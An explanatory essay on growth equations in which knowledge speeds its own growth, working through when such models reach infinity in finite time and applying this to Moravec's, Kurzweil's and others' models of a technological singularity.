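# Growth models with feedback from accumulated knowledge, and when they reach infinity in finite time

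## What does it mean for knowledge to speed up its own growth?

People use what they already know to find out more. Economists, demographers and computer scientists have built growth models in which the amount of existing knowledge affects how fast new knowledge arrives. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is, and the predicted growth depends on its strength. If the feedback is weak, progress slows down. If it is somewhat stronger, knowledge grows by a steady percentage. If it is stronger still, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in some models the doubling times shrink so quickly that the amount of knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date.

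The basic observation has good historical support. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel economics prize, describes the work of the economic historian Joel Mokyr. He distinguishes knowledge of why something works from knowledge of how to do it, such as recipes and technical drawings. Incomes in Britain and Sweden hardly rose between the early 14th century and the start of the 18th, despite windmills and the printing press. Mokyr attributes this to craftsmen and natural philosophers working apart, so that one invention did not lead to the next. Once the two groups began to learn from each other, each kind of knowledge helped the other grow. For example, discoveries about atmospheric pressure and vacuums helped engineers improve the steam engine.

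Knowledge also differs from other things an economy accumulates. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can use the same method of crop rotation at once. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason, and Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, traces increasing returns in the economy to this property.

A small example from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shows how much difference growth in technology makes. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. In each generation people reinvest, and every input gains as many units as the economy was producing when the generation began. In the first generation, labour, capital and skills go from 1 to 2, which doubles output. Technology also doubles, which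 doubles output again, to 4. In the next generation each input gains 4 units and so triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. A third generation brings output to 1,764. If technology instead stays at 1 while the other inputs grow by the same rule, output only doubles each generation, to 2, 4 and then 8.

### Stocks, rates and returns

The stock of knowledge, A, is a number that represents accumulated technology or ideas. It has no natural unit. Economists usually measure it by its effects, and say that A has doubled when the same workers and machines produce twice as much.

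Two quantities describe how fast A is rising. The rate of change, dA/dt, is the amount added per unit of time. The growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is that amount as a proportion of A. When the growth rate is constant, A doubles at regular intervals. The length of each interval, called the doubling time, is roughly 70 years divided by the annual percentage growth rate. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives the examples of a bank account growing at 1% a year, which takes about 70 years to double, and a national economy growing at 3%, which takes about 23. Many industrial countries have sustained growth of almost 2% a year since the early 19th century. At that rate, incomes double about every 35 years, or over a working life, as the Nobel Prize paper puts it.

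A differential equation is a rule that gives the rate of change of a quantity at each moment. To write down feedback, one lets the rate depend on the quantity itself. The simplest case is

dA/dt = kA,

where k is a fixed number. Twice the knowledge means twice as much new knowledge per year. The solution is exponential growth, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting stock and k is the growth rate.

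Nothing guarantees that the relationship is one of strict proportion. The usual way to allow for other cases is to raise A to a power:

dA/dt = kA^(1+b).

Here b is the amount by which the exponent exceeds one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems, starts from this equation but writes the whole exponent as r, a letter that other authors use for a different quantity. Returns to knowledge are constant if doubling A exactly doubles dA/dt, increasing if dA/dt more than doubles, and diminishing if it less than doubles.

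| Exponent on A (1 + b) | Returns | dA/dt when A doubles | Growth rate when A doubles | Path of A over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | diminishing | halves | falls to a quarter | slower than a straight line |
| 0 | diminishing | stays the same | halves | straight line |
| 1/2 | diminishing | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | quadratic |
| 1 | constant | × 2 | stays the same | exponential |
| 2 | increasing | × 4 | × 2 | hyperbolic |

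The row for one half shows that the phrase "knowledge speeds up its own growth" is ambiguous. With that exponent, researchers who know more add more each year, so doubling the stock of knowledge raises annual additions by 41%. But the additions rise more slowly than the stock, so the growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer than the last. Feedback is therefore compatible with diminishing returns. Knowledge raises its own percentage growth rate only when the exponent exceeds one.

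The answer also depends on how progress is measured. In a follow-up CITP post, Felten notes that the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. He takes this as a case of exponential inputs producing only linear improvement. But chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A 100-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of 64%, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 1.8. If skill were measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same games would show exponential growth. This doesn't make Felten wrong about the ratings, but a claim about the shape of progress means little unless we know what A measures.

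### Doublings that add up to a date

An easy way to get a feel for these equations is to forget the curves and list how long each doubling takes.

Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If the first takes two years, so does each later one, and after twenty years A has doubled ten times and is about a thousand times its starting value. A eventually passes any given level, but the time this takes grows without limit as the level rises.

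Under diminishing returns, each doubling takes longer than the last. With an exponent of zero, successive doublings take 2, 4, 8 and 16 years, and after twenty years A has reached only eleven times its starting value. World population's doubling time has also lengthened over the last half-century, though the cause may be different. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, so the implied doubling time has risen from about 33 years to about 66.

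Now let each doubling take half as long as the one before: 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4.

The sum never passes 4, however many terms one adds, because each new interval covers half of the time that was left. So an unlimited number of doublings fits inside four years. The tenth doubling, which takes A past a thousand times its starting value, comes about a day and a half before the four years are up. The twentieth takes it past a million times its starting value, with about two minutes to go. A passes every finite level before the end of year four, and in this sense it "becomes infinite" at that date.

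This list of intervals belongs to the last row of the table. When the exponent is 2, the growth rate doubles each time A doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long. If A starts at 1 and k is 1/4 per year, the solution is

A(t) = 4/(4 − t).

Putting in t = 2, 3 and 3.5 gives 2, 4 and 8, as it should, and at t = 4 the denominator is zero. Growth is called hyperbolic when A varies as 1/(T − t) raised to some positive power, where T is the time at which A becomes infinite. The economist Robert Solow, quoted by Roodman, contrasted this with exponential growth by saying that it is one thing to say that a quantity will eventually exceed any bound, and quite another to say that it will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

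A can double at ever shorter intervals without reaching infinity in finite time. Suppose the nth doubling takes 2/n years, so that the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 2/3 of a year, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. These intervals also shrink toward zero, and A overtakes every exponential, but the sum of the intervals grows without limit, so A is still finite at every date. Growth that overtakes every exponential is called superexponential. Whether it reaches infinity in finite time depends on how quickly the intervals shrink, and there is an exact condition for this.

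The halving intervals come from a thought experiment about computers. *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis by Chalmers (2010), quotes a version from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of work by human engineers. Artificial engineers of the same ability then take over, running on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. The next takes the same amount of work, but they now run twice as fast and finish it in one calendar year. The one after takes six months, and so on, approaching a limit at year four. The argument makes two large assumptions, that every doubling takes the same amount of work and that only thinking speed limits the engineers, not the time needed for experiments or manufacturing. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorses its reasoning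 from hardware trends.

An earlier version does not use the fixed sequence. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that the cost of computing halves every four years with only the human computer scientists of the day working, and that the pace of improvement is proportional to the size of the research community, including both humans and machines. A community twice as large would halve the cost in two years. He added a steady flow of money to buy more artificial researchers at the falling price. If the annual budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the initial price, his equations reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget, they take about eleven years.

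### A singularity in a model and a singularity in history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. A finite-time singularity, or blow-up, is a date at which the solution of a growth equation becomes infinite. It is a property of the equation, and one can prove it mathematically. A "technological singularity", by contrast, is a supposed event in history, and writers have used the term for very different events.

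Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity", including accelerating change, machines that improve themselves, a horizon past which nobody can predict, and the moment when growth begins to slow. Only one of the nine, infinite progress in finite time, is the mathematical sense, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the word, also disowns that sense. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he explains that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but it is hard for an outsider to see in.

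Most people who write equations that reach infinity do not expect infinite growth in reality. Solomonoff observed that such infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, but he thought a growth factor of at least 100 within the eleven years was very likely. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the unlimited version of the argument, but thinks that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level before reaching physical limits. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a real infinity. Some economists nevertheless hold that an infinity is reason enough to reject a model.

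So rejecting a literal infinity does not rule out much faster growth. Felten argues in his CITP post that there is no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed the second point in the comments, writing that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether they could reach 10% or 100% a year before they stop rising, since most people would call that a singularity whether or not anything became infinite.

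It seems right to ask how far a real process follows the hyperbola, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. At the end of year three, the curve that blows up at year four is at 4, while an ordinary exponential that starts with the same two-year doubling is at about 2.8. If the real process leaves the hyperbola there, the difference is modest and would be hard to detect in noisy data. If it follows the hyperbola for ten doublings and then stops growing, it ends at about a thousand, when the exponential has not quite reached 4. Growth is finite in both cases, but as Ord points out, a hyperbola that describes only a short stretch of time can still cover a very large range of A.

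## Which growth equations reach infinity in finite time?

Adding up doublings by hand works when the intervals follow a simple pattern. To cover other cases, write the feedback as

dA/dt = f(A),

where f is any rule that gives the rate of change for each level of A. One can then add up the time in much smaller steps than doublings.

### The time to infinity

Suppose A has to rise by a tiny amount dA. It is rising at f(A) per year, so this takes dA/f(A) years, just as driving one kilometre at 50 kilometres an hour takes a fiftieth of an hour. Adding up these small times gives the time that A needs to climb from its starting level A₀ to a higher level A₁:

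t(A₁) = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to A₁.

Letting A₁ grow without limit gives the time to infinity:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

A blow-up requires that f be positive at every level from A₀ upward and that this integral be finite. If both conditions hold, A becomes infinite at date T. If f is positive but the integral is infinite, A eventually passes every level but is finite at every date. This is Osgood's criterion, which W. F. Osgood established in 1898, according to *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014). *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) adds the technical requirement that f be "locally Lipschitz", which rules out infinitely steep stretches of f and ensures that only one path leads from each starting point.

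It matters that f is positive because A stops growing at any level where f falls to zero. Suppose that existing knowledge produces new knowledge at a rate of 0.02A² a year, but people lose or forget 1% of the stock each year, so that f(A) = 0.02A² − 0.01A. This is negative whenever A is between 0 and 0.5. A stock that starts at 0.4 therefore shrinks toward zero, while one that starts at 1 becomes infinite after about 69 years. Without the losses, the first stock would become infinite after 125 years and the second after 50.

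Whether the integral is finite depends only on how f behaves at arbitrarily high levels of A. As long as f is positive, A reaches any given level in a finite time, so the values of f below that level affect when a blow-up happens but not whether it happens.

The integral can also be written in terms of the growth rate, f(A)/A. A 1% rise in A takes about 0.01 divided by the growth rate, and T is the sum of these times over infinitely many 1% rises. T is therefore infinite if the growth rate rises but then levels off. For example, if growth speeds up from 2% to 10% a year and stays there, every later doubling takes about seven years, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is infinite.

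The same change of viewpoint helps with computer simulations. Polyanin and Shingareva (2017), in *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations*, describe how standard methods, which use fixed time steps, fail near a blow-up. Some step past the blow-up time and then overflow, which makes it hard to see what went wrong. Others give negative values before reaching it. One remedy Polyanin and Shingareva propose is to step forward in the logarithm of A and compute the time, which then converges quickly to T.

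### The power law and its dates

For the power law dA/dt = kA^(1+b), the integral is easy to do. Put everything that involves A on one side:

A^(−(1+b)) dA = k dt.

Smith and Moore, in a teaching exercise for the Mathematical Association of America, set students this same separation for a model of faster-than-exponential growth. If b is positive, integrating the left side from A₀ to infinity gives 1/(bA₀^b), so that

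T = 1/(b k A₀^b).

The quantity kA₀^b is the growth rate at the start, since it is dA/dt divided by A when A = A₀. Calling it g gives

T = 1/(b g).

The path follows from the same integral. At any level A, the time left before the blow-up is 1/(b k A^b). As a fraction of T, this is (A₀/A)^b, and it must equal 1 − t/T. Solving for A,

A(t) = A₀ (1 − t/T)^(−1/b).

If b is zero, the integral from A₀ to A₁ is log(A₁/A₀)/k, where log is the natural logarithm. This grows without limit as A₁ increases, so exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time. The integral also grows without limit if b is negative.

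The table shows what happens when A starts out growing at 2% a year.

| b | Blow-up | First doubling takes | Each later doubling | A/A₀ in year 25 | Year 40 | Year 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 50 | 25 years | 50% shorter than the last | 2.00 | 5.00 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | year 100 | 29.3 years | 29% shorter | 1.78 | 2.78 | 3.84 |
| 0.1 | year 500 | 33.5 years | 7% shorter | 1.67 | 2.30 | 2.81 |
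| 0 | never | 34.7 years | the same | 1.65 | 2.23 | 2.66 |

With b = 1, A takes the first half of the time to infinity to double once, and its infinitely many other doublings all happen in the second half. At the halfway point, in year 25, a 2% exponential has grown by 65%, so the hyperbola is only about a fifth higher. It is more than twice as high as the exponential in year 40 and nearly nineteen times as high in year 49.

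With b = 0.1, the two curves differ by about 3% after forty years, so they would be very hard to tell apart in real data over that period. But by year 250, halfway to the blow-up, the hyperbola has reached about a thousand times its starting level and the exponential about 150 times.

The formula T = 1/(b g) also works from any later date, if g is the growth rate at that date. With b = 0.1, the blow-up is 500 years away if growth is 2%, and 50 years away if growth is 20%. When b is small, the date is sensitive to its exact value. If growth is 2% and b is between 0.05 and 0.15, the blow-up could be anywhere from 333 to 1,000 years away. If the range for b includes zero, there may be no blow-up. The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, noted that the singularity moves further into the future as the exponent falls toward one, but still occurs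 for any exponent above one.

These dates assume that the rule stays the same over time. Polyanin and Shingareva solve a case in which the exponent is 2 but the coefficient k falls linearly to zero. With a starting growth rate of 2%, a constant k would give a blow-up in year 50. Their solution implies that A still becomes infinite if k takes at least 100 years to reach zero. If it takes 200 years, the blow-up comes in about year 59. If it takes 80 years, the feedback fades too soon to produce a singularity, and A stops growing at five times its starting value.

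### Between exponential and singular growth

In the power law, every exponent above one gives a blow-up and every exponent of one or less gives none. But some rules grow faster than A and more slowly than any higher power of A, and some of these give superexponential growth with no singularity. Ord uses the example

dA/dt = A log A.

The growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit, so A overtakes every exponential. To see whether it blows up, let x = log A. The growth rate of A is the same thing as the rate of change of x, so the equation turns into

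dx/dt = x.

Here x grows exponentially, so it does not reach infinity in finite time. A is the exponential of x, so A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is called double exponential growth.

Squaring the logarithm gives the rule dA/dt = A(log A)². With x = log A, this becomes dx/dt = x², which is the power law with b = 1. So x becomes infinite in finite time, and A becomes infinite at the same moment.

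Adding up the doubling times gives the same result. Under A log A, the growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings so far, so the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. As in the earlier example of 2/n years, the sum of these times has no limit, so A doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Under A(log A)², the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n². If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 6 months, the third takes less than 3 months, and A reaches infinity after about 3.3 years.

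Each further logarithm in the growth rule adds another exponential to the solution, and raising the last factor to any power above one produces a singularity. For example, the rule A log A log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which has no singularity, but squaring the factor log(log A) makes the solution reach infinity in finite time. The table lists selected cases from a longer list by Ord. Its middle column shows the general shape of the path, without constants.

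| f(A) | A(t) | Becomes infinite in finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t | no |
| √A | t² | no |
| A | e^t | no |
| A log A | exp(e^t) | no |
| A log A log(log A) | exp(exp(e^t)) | no |
| A log A (log(log A))² | exp(exp(1/(T − t))) | yes |
| A (log A)² | exp(1/(T − t)) | yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(T − t)^1000 | yes |
| A² | 1/(T − t) | yes |
| A³ | 1/√(T − t) | yes |
| e^A | −log(T − t) | yes |

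No function in this sequence marks the exact border, since one can always add another logarithm. Polyanin and Shingareva give a simpler test that covers most cases. If f(A) divided by some power of A above the first tends to a positive number or to infinity, then A blows up. The rules in the last four rows of the table all pass this test. A(log A)² fails it, because any power of A eventually outgrows any power of log A, but A still blows up under this rule, so failing the test does not rule out a singularity.

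The logarithmic rules are awkward because they depend on the unit of A, whereas changing the unit in a power law only changes k. Since log A is zero when A = 1, a stock that starts at 1 under dA/dt = A log A stays there forever, and one that starts lower shrinks. Moravec avoids this by using 1 + log A, which is positive at the start if A₀ = 1. His solution is then A = exp(e^t − 1).

Ord argues that double exponential growth, which lies between exponential and singular growth, may look very unlikely because people assume a power law. Under that assumption, even exponential growth requires an exponent of exactly one, which is why economists often call it a "knife-edge" case. But suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt is proportional to A log A, which produces double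 exponential growth. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form for similar reasons. Ord still regards the zone between exponential and singular growth as narrow when change is continuous, since any tendency for researchers to duplicate each other's work, or for ideas to get harder to find, could easily push a process out of it. He thinks the zone becomes much wider once one allows for the time that each turn of the feedback loop takes.

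For many practical purposes, a double exponential differs little from a singularity. If the nth doubling takes 2/n years, the first thousand doublings take about 15 years. No physical quantity can double a thousand times, since even the number of atoms in the observable universe is less than 2 to the power of 300. A process that began to follow this rule would reach some limit within a few years, even though the rule never gives an infinite value.

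Whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale used to measure progress, as with chess ratings, but Ord points out that whether it reaches infinity in finite time depends less on the scale. With the substitution x = log A, A becomes infinite on a given date if and only if x does. A singularity disappears only under a scale that maps an infinite range onto a finite one. For example, a machine's mean time between failures goes to infinity as its reliability reaches 100%, while reliability itself stays finite.

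### Singular curves that are not hyperbolas

Every blow-up under the power law is hyperbolic, but other rules produce singularities with quite different shapes. In the next table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year under each rule. The second column gives the elasticity of f at the start, which is the percentage by which f rises when A rises by 1%. For a power law, the elasticity equals the exponent, 1 + b, at every level of A.

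| dA/dt | Elasticity at the start | A in year 25 | Year 40 | Year 49 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 A | 1 | 1.65 | 2.23 | 2.66 | never |
| 0.02 A (1 + log A) | 2 | 1.91 | 3.41 | 5.28 | never |
| 0.02 e^(A−1) | 1 | 1.69 | 2.61 | 4.91 | year 50 |
| 0.02 A² | 2 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 50.0 | year 50 |
| 0.02 A (1 + log A)² | 3 | 2.72 | 54.6 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | year 50 |

The last three rules all reach infinity in year 50, but along very different curves. The squared-logarithm curve eventually grows faster than any hyperbola, but it spreads its growth over more of the period. By year 45 it has passed 8,000, while the hyperbola is at 10. Ord calls this kind of singular growth unusually mild because much less of the rise happens in the final moments.

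The exponential rule, by contrast, has the solution A = 1 − log(1 − t/50), which Polyanin and Shingareva call a logarithmic singularity. One second before the end of year 50, A is only about 22, while the hyperbola has passed 1.5 billion, but A still reaches infinity in the remaining second. For most of the fifty years, A is also below the double exponential in the second row, which has no singularity, and overtakes it only in the last several months.

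So knowing that a singularity exists does little to help predict how large A will be at any time before it. Knowledge grows a hundredfold in the next 45 years under one of these singular equations, but not under the other two.

### What a local measurement can show

For a real process, researchers can observe f only over a limited range of A. If f is a power law, its elasticity is the same everywhere, so measuring it in that range is enough to tell whether the process will reach infinity in finite time, which happens if the elasticity is above one. If the form of f is unknown, the measurement is not enough, because the outcome depends on how f behaves at arbitrarily large values of A, beyond any observed range.

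The second and fourth rules in the table above start with the same level, the same growth rate and the same elasticity of 2, but only one of them reaches infinity, in year 50. The third rule also reaches infinity in year 50, although it starts with an elasticity of exactly 1, as in an ordinary exponential. If it started at A = 0.5 instead, its initial elasticity would be only 0.5, which looks like diminishing returns, but it would still reach infinity after about 82 years.

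Convexity doesn't determine whether a growth equation reaches infinity in finite time either. A function is convex if its slope never falls as A rises. A log A is convex but doesn't blow up, and a rule can also blow up without being convex. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one year. Cutting a narrow notch around each power of two, so that f dips to A at exactly 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on and recovers within half a unit on either side, makes f non-convex. Even if f stayed at its lowest value across every notch, crossing them all would take only about a year, because each notch is half as large relative to A as the one before. A would therefore still become infinite within two years.

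The notched rule is also an exception to Polyanin and Shingareva's claim that a blow-up requires f(A)/A to tend to infinity. This ratio is the growth rate, and in the example it keeps falling back to its starting value. Their condition is correct if f never decreases, which is true of most growth models. But in general, as Ord says, faster growth in some places can make up for weak growth in others, as long as f is always positive. For the same reason, small disturbances, such as adding a constant to f or letting it fluctuate slightly, don't usually matter. They change the result only if f reaches zero somewhere.

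Rising growth rates also don't show whether a quantity will reach infinity in finite time. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by the same amount each month, A follows a path of roughly exp(0.05t²), with t in months. This growth is superexponential, but A is finite at every date. A can reach infinity in finite time only if its growth rate does too, and a rate that rises by a fixed amount each month stays finite. The corresponding equation has dA/dt proportional to A√(log A), which increases more slowly with A than even A log A.

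Even a very long record of growth would not help much in telling whether an equation near the border reaches infinity in finite time. For example, A(log A)^1.1 has a singularity and A log A does not, but the ratio between the two rules changes by only 7% while A rises from a thousand to a million. An economy growing at 2% a year would take about 345 years to grow that much, and real measurements of research output are much too inaccurate to detect a 7% change.

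Ord nevertheless thinks that an elasticity above one should count as some evidence for a blow-up, and an elasticity below one as some evidence against. This seems reasonable, since simple rules are more plausible than notched ones. He also suggests looking at how the elasticity has changed. Under a power law it stays constant, while under A(1 + log A) it falls from 2 to 1.3 as A grows tenfold from its starting value. A falling elasticity would therefore be evidence against a power law, but it would not rule out a singularity. Under A(1 + log A)², the elasticity also falls toward one, from 3 to 1.6 over the same tenfold rise, yet A reaches infinity in year 50.

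## Can weaker returns to knowledge still produce a singularity?

In models of computing, the feedback runs through two links. Knowledge of how to build computers makes them more powerful, and more powerful computers help to find new knowledge. Moravec and Kurzweil both write V for computing power and W for this knowledge, which is the same kind of quantity as A. Combining the links gives the single equation dW/dt = f(W), so the blow-up integral still determines whether W becomes infinite. But the combined effect is easy to misjudge because returns can be weak at one link and strong at the other.

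### Computers that add to knowledge

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, began with a very strong link. (Vernor Vinge is the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay gave the technological singularity its name.) He assumed that each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, so that in suitable units

V = exp(W).

His reason is that independent improvements multiply one another. A better sorting algorithm might get the same result with half the computation. A simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a new kind of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together these would make a computer eight times as useful.

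He then considered who produces the knowledge. If a constant number of people work at a steady pace without help from computers, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), so computing power doubles at regular intervals, as in Moore's law.

If computers do all the research, and their output is proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V = exp(W). The solution is

W = log(−1/t), V = −1/t,

where t counts up from negative values to a singularity at t = 0. Computing power follows a hyperbola here, since dV/dt = V². Knowledge also becomes infinite, but only as fast as a logarithm does.

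Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working while computers gradually overtake them. In that case dW/dt = 1 + V, and

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), W = log V.

The singularity is again at t = 0. To convert this to years, suppose that human researchers alone would double computing power every two years. When V = 1, computers contribute as much as people do, and under the formula the singularity is exactly one of these doubling times away, or two years. Computers working alone from the same point would take about 2.9 years. Human help matters much more early on. If computers begin with a thousandth of the human contribution, people and computers together reach infinity in about 20 years, while computers alone would take about 2,900.

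The table follows people and computers working together over the last twenty years.

| Years before the singularity | Computers' contribution (humans' = 1) | Computing power (start = 1) | Steady two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 33 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 341 | 256 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,023 | 512 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2,470 | 724 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 29,000 | 989 |

Ten years before the singularity, computing power is only 3% above the steady trend, and two years before, it is only double the trend. Someone who had watched Moore's law hold for a decade could not tell from the trend that it was about to break.

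### Making each doubling harder

Moravec called his exponential link "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, so improvements don't all multiply. Searching a larger body of knowledge may also take more computation. He therefore tried weaker links, such as V = exp(√W) and V = exp(W^(1/4)), and found that they still produced a singularity.

Counting doublings of V makes this easier to see. Under exp(W), every doubling takes the same amount of new knowledge. Under exp(√W), the total knowledge needed for n doublings is proportional to n², so the tenth doubling takes 19 times as much as the first. Under exp(W^(1/4)), the total is proportional to n⁴, and the tenth doubling takes about 3,400 times as much. But by then the computers doing the research are roughly a thousand times faster. The knowledge required grows like a power of n while the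 speed grows like 2^n, so the doubling times eventually shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

With V = W, the required knowledge also doubles each time. It grows in proportion to the speed of the computers, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential.

Moravec was surprised to find a singularity even with V = W². He derived this rule by assuming that both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge. With the human contribution included, dW/dt = W² + 1. Starting from W = 0, the solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

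The next table gives the time to infinity for several links when people and computers both do research and W starts at zero. One unit of time is how long people alone would take to add one unit of knowledge. The exponential links start at V = 1 and the others at V = 0.

| Link | Time to infinity |
|---|---|
| V = exp(W) | 0.69 |
| V = exp(√W) | 1.64 |
| V = exp(W^(1/4)) | 22.7 |
| V = W² | 1.57 |
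| V = W | never; W = e^t − 1 |
| V = √W | never; W grows roughly as t² |

The weakest exponential link, exp(W^(1/4)), takes much longer to reach infinity than V = W². It eventually outgrows every power of W, but it doesn't overtake W² for good until W is above 460,000. So the asymptotic strength of a link decides whether there is a singularity but can be a bad guide to when it occurs.

In 1999 Moravec couldn't solve the cases between V = W and V = W², and guessed, perhaps jokingly, that growth just short of a singularity would be too rapid to compute. His 2003 note showed that raising W to any power above one is enough to produce a singularity.

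### Concave links and concave exponents

Sandberg's overview summarises these results by saying that computing power can be a concave increasing function of knowledge and still produce finite-time singularities. As most mathematicians use the word, this is wrong. A function is concave if its slope never rises as W increases, so its graph lies on or below each of its tangent lines. If V is a concave function of W, there are therefore fixed numbers p and q such that

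dW/dt = V ≤ p + qW.

The right-hand side gives at most exponential growth, and adding a constant number of human researchers only raises p. A concave link therefore can't produce a singularity when new knowledge is proportional to computing power.

In Moravec's formula, V = exp(√W), the exponent √W is concave, but V itself is convex once W exceeds one. At W = 100, √W is 10 while exp(√W) is about 22,000. Suppose that computers do all the research and knowledge starts at W = 1. Under V = exp(√W), knowledge becomes infinite after 4/e, or about 1.47, units of time. Under V = √W, the solution is W = (1 + t/2)², so knowledge has only about tripled by then.

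Sandberg may have used "concave" to mean what is usually called convex, since he describes an exponential curve as concave earlier in the same paper. Convexity would fit Moravec's examples better, although it isn't enough for a singularity either.

Returns to knowledge can be much weaker than Moravec first assumed and still produce a singularity, because his assumption was far above the threshold for one. But if each addition to knowledge adds less computing power than the one before, there is no singularity unless something else in the loop compensates.

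### The case for a double exponential

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) made computing power proportional to knowledge, and new knowledge proportional to computing power. With this borderline feedback, both grow exponentially but do not reach infinity in finite time. He called the assumption conservative because he agreed that improvements generally multiply.

Plain exponential growth did not fit his data, however. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. To explain the acceleration, he brought in the money spent on computing and assumed that it grows at a steady rate g of its own. The equation becomes

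dW/dt = k e^(gt) W,

where k is the growth rate of knowledge at the start. This growth rate now rises exponentially, and the solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp((k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)).

The 2001 essay gives a different solution, and Sandberg repeats it. In that solution, the logarithm of W rises as t², so W grows more slowly than a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a true double exponential.

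All of the acceleration in this model comes from the budget. Sandberg objects that it isn't clear why the budget should grow on a fixed schedule, when a more knowledgeable society would presumably be richer and could spend more. He argues that the model would have a finite-time singularity if there were any positive feedback from knowledge to resources. This is true if spending rises as any positive power of W. For example, if knowledge starts out doubling every two years and spending rises as W^0.1, the singularity comes after about 29 years. But "any positive feedback" is slightly too strong, because the result is still a double exponential if spending rises as 1 + log W.

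There is also a problem with the size of the effect. Kurzweil's fitted curve for calculations per second per thousand dollars is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

Its growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to spending on computing, so spending should also have risen 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. The 2005 appendix puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year, which would imply hundreds of billions in 1900. Real spending must have grown far more than 3.4-fold, which means that much of the increase must have gone into something other than faster progress. The model produces the right type of curve, but its mechanism doesn't match the data it was meant to explain.

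Kurzweil defended the double exponential on other grounds in an exchange with Moravec and Vinge. One argument was that exponential growth in computing often buys only linear gains, as with chess ratings. If research is like this, new knowledge is proportional to the logarithm of computing power:

dW/dt = log V.

Combining dW/dt = log V with Moravec's link V = exp(W) gives dW/dt = W. Knowledge then grows exponentially, and computing power, which is the exponential of knowledge, grows as a double exponential. This result depends on both equations. With Kurzweil's proportional link instead of Moravec's, dW/dt would be log W, and knowledge would grow more slowly than an exponential.

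The table shows how W grows for different combinations of the two links.

| | dW/dt = log V | dW/dt = √V | dW/dt = V |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = W | slower than exponential | quadratic | exponential |
| V = W² | slower than exponential | exponential | singularity |
| V = exp(√W) | quadratic | singularity | singularity |
| V = exp(W) | exponential | singularity | singularity |

Diminishing returns to computing power, as in the middle column, do not prevent a singularity if improvements multiply. Under V = exp(W), W would still become infinite in finite time even if computing power entered research only as V^0.01. Kurzweil's argument requires logarithmic or nearly logarithmic returns.

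Chess is weak evidence for that, because the linear trend depends on the rating scale, and here the scale is fixed by Moravec's definition of a unit of knowledge as whatever multiplies computing power by a fixed factor. We therefore need to know how many such improvements researchers find when they have ten times as much computing power, and we can learn little about this from a chess program's rating.

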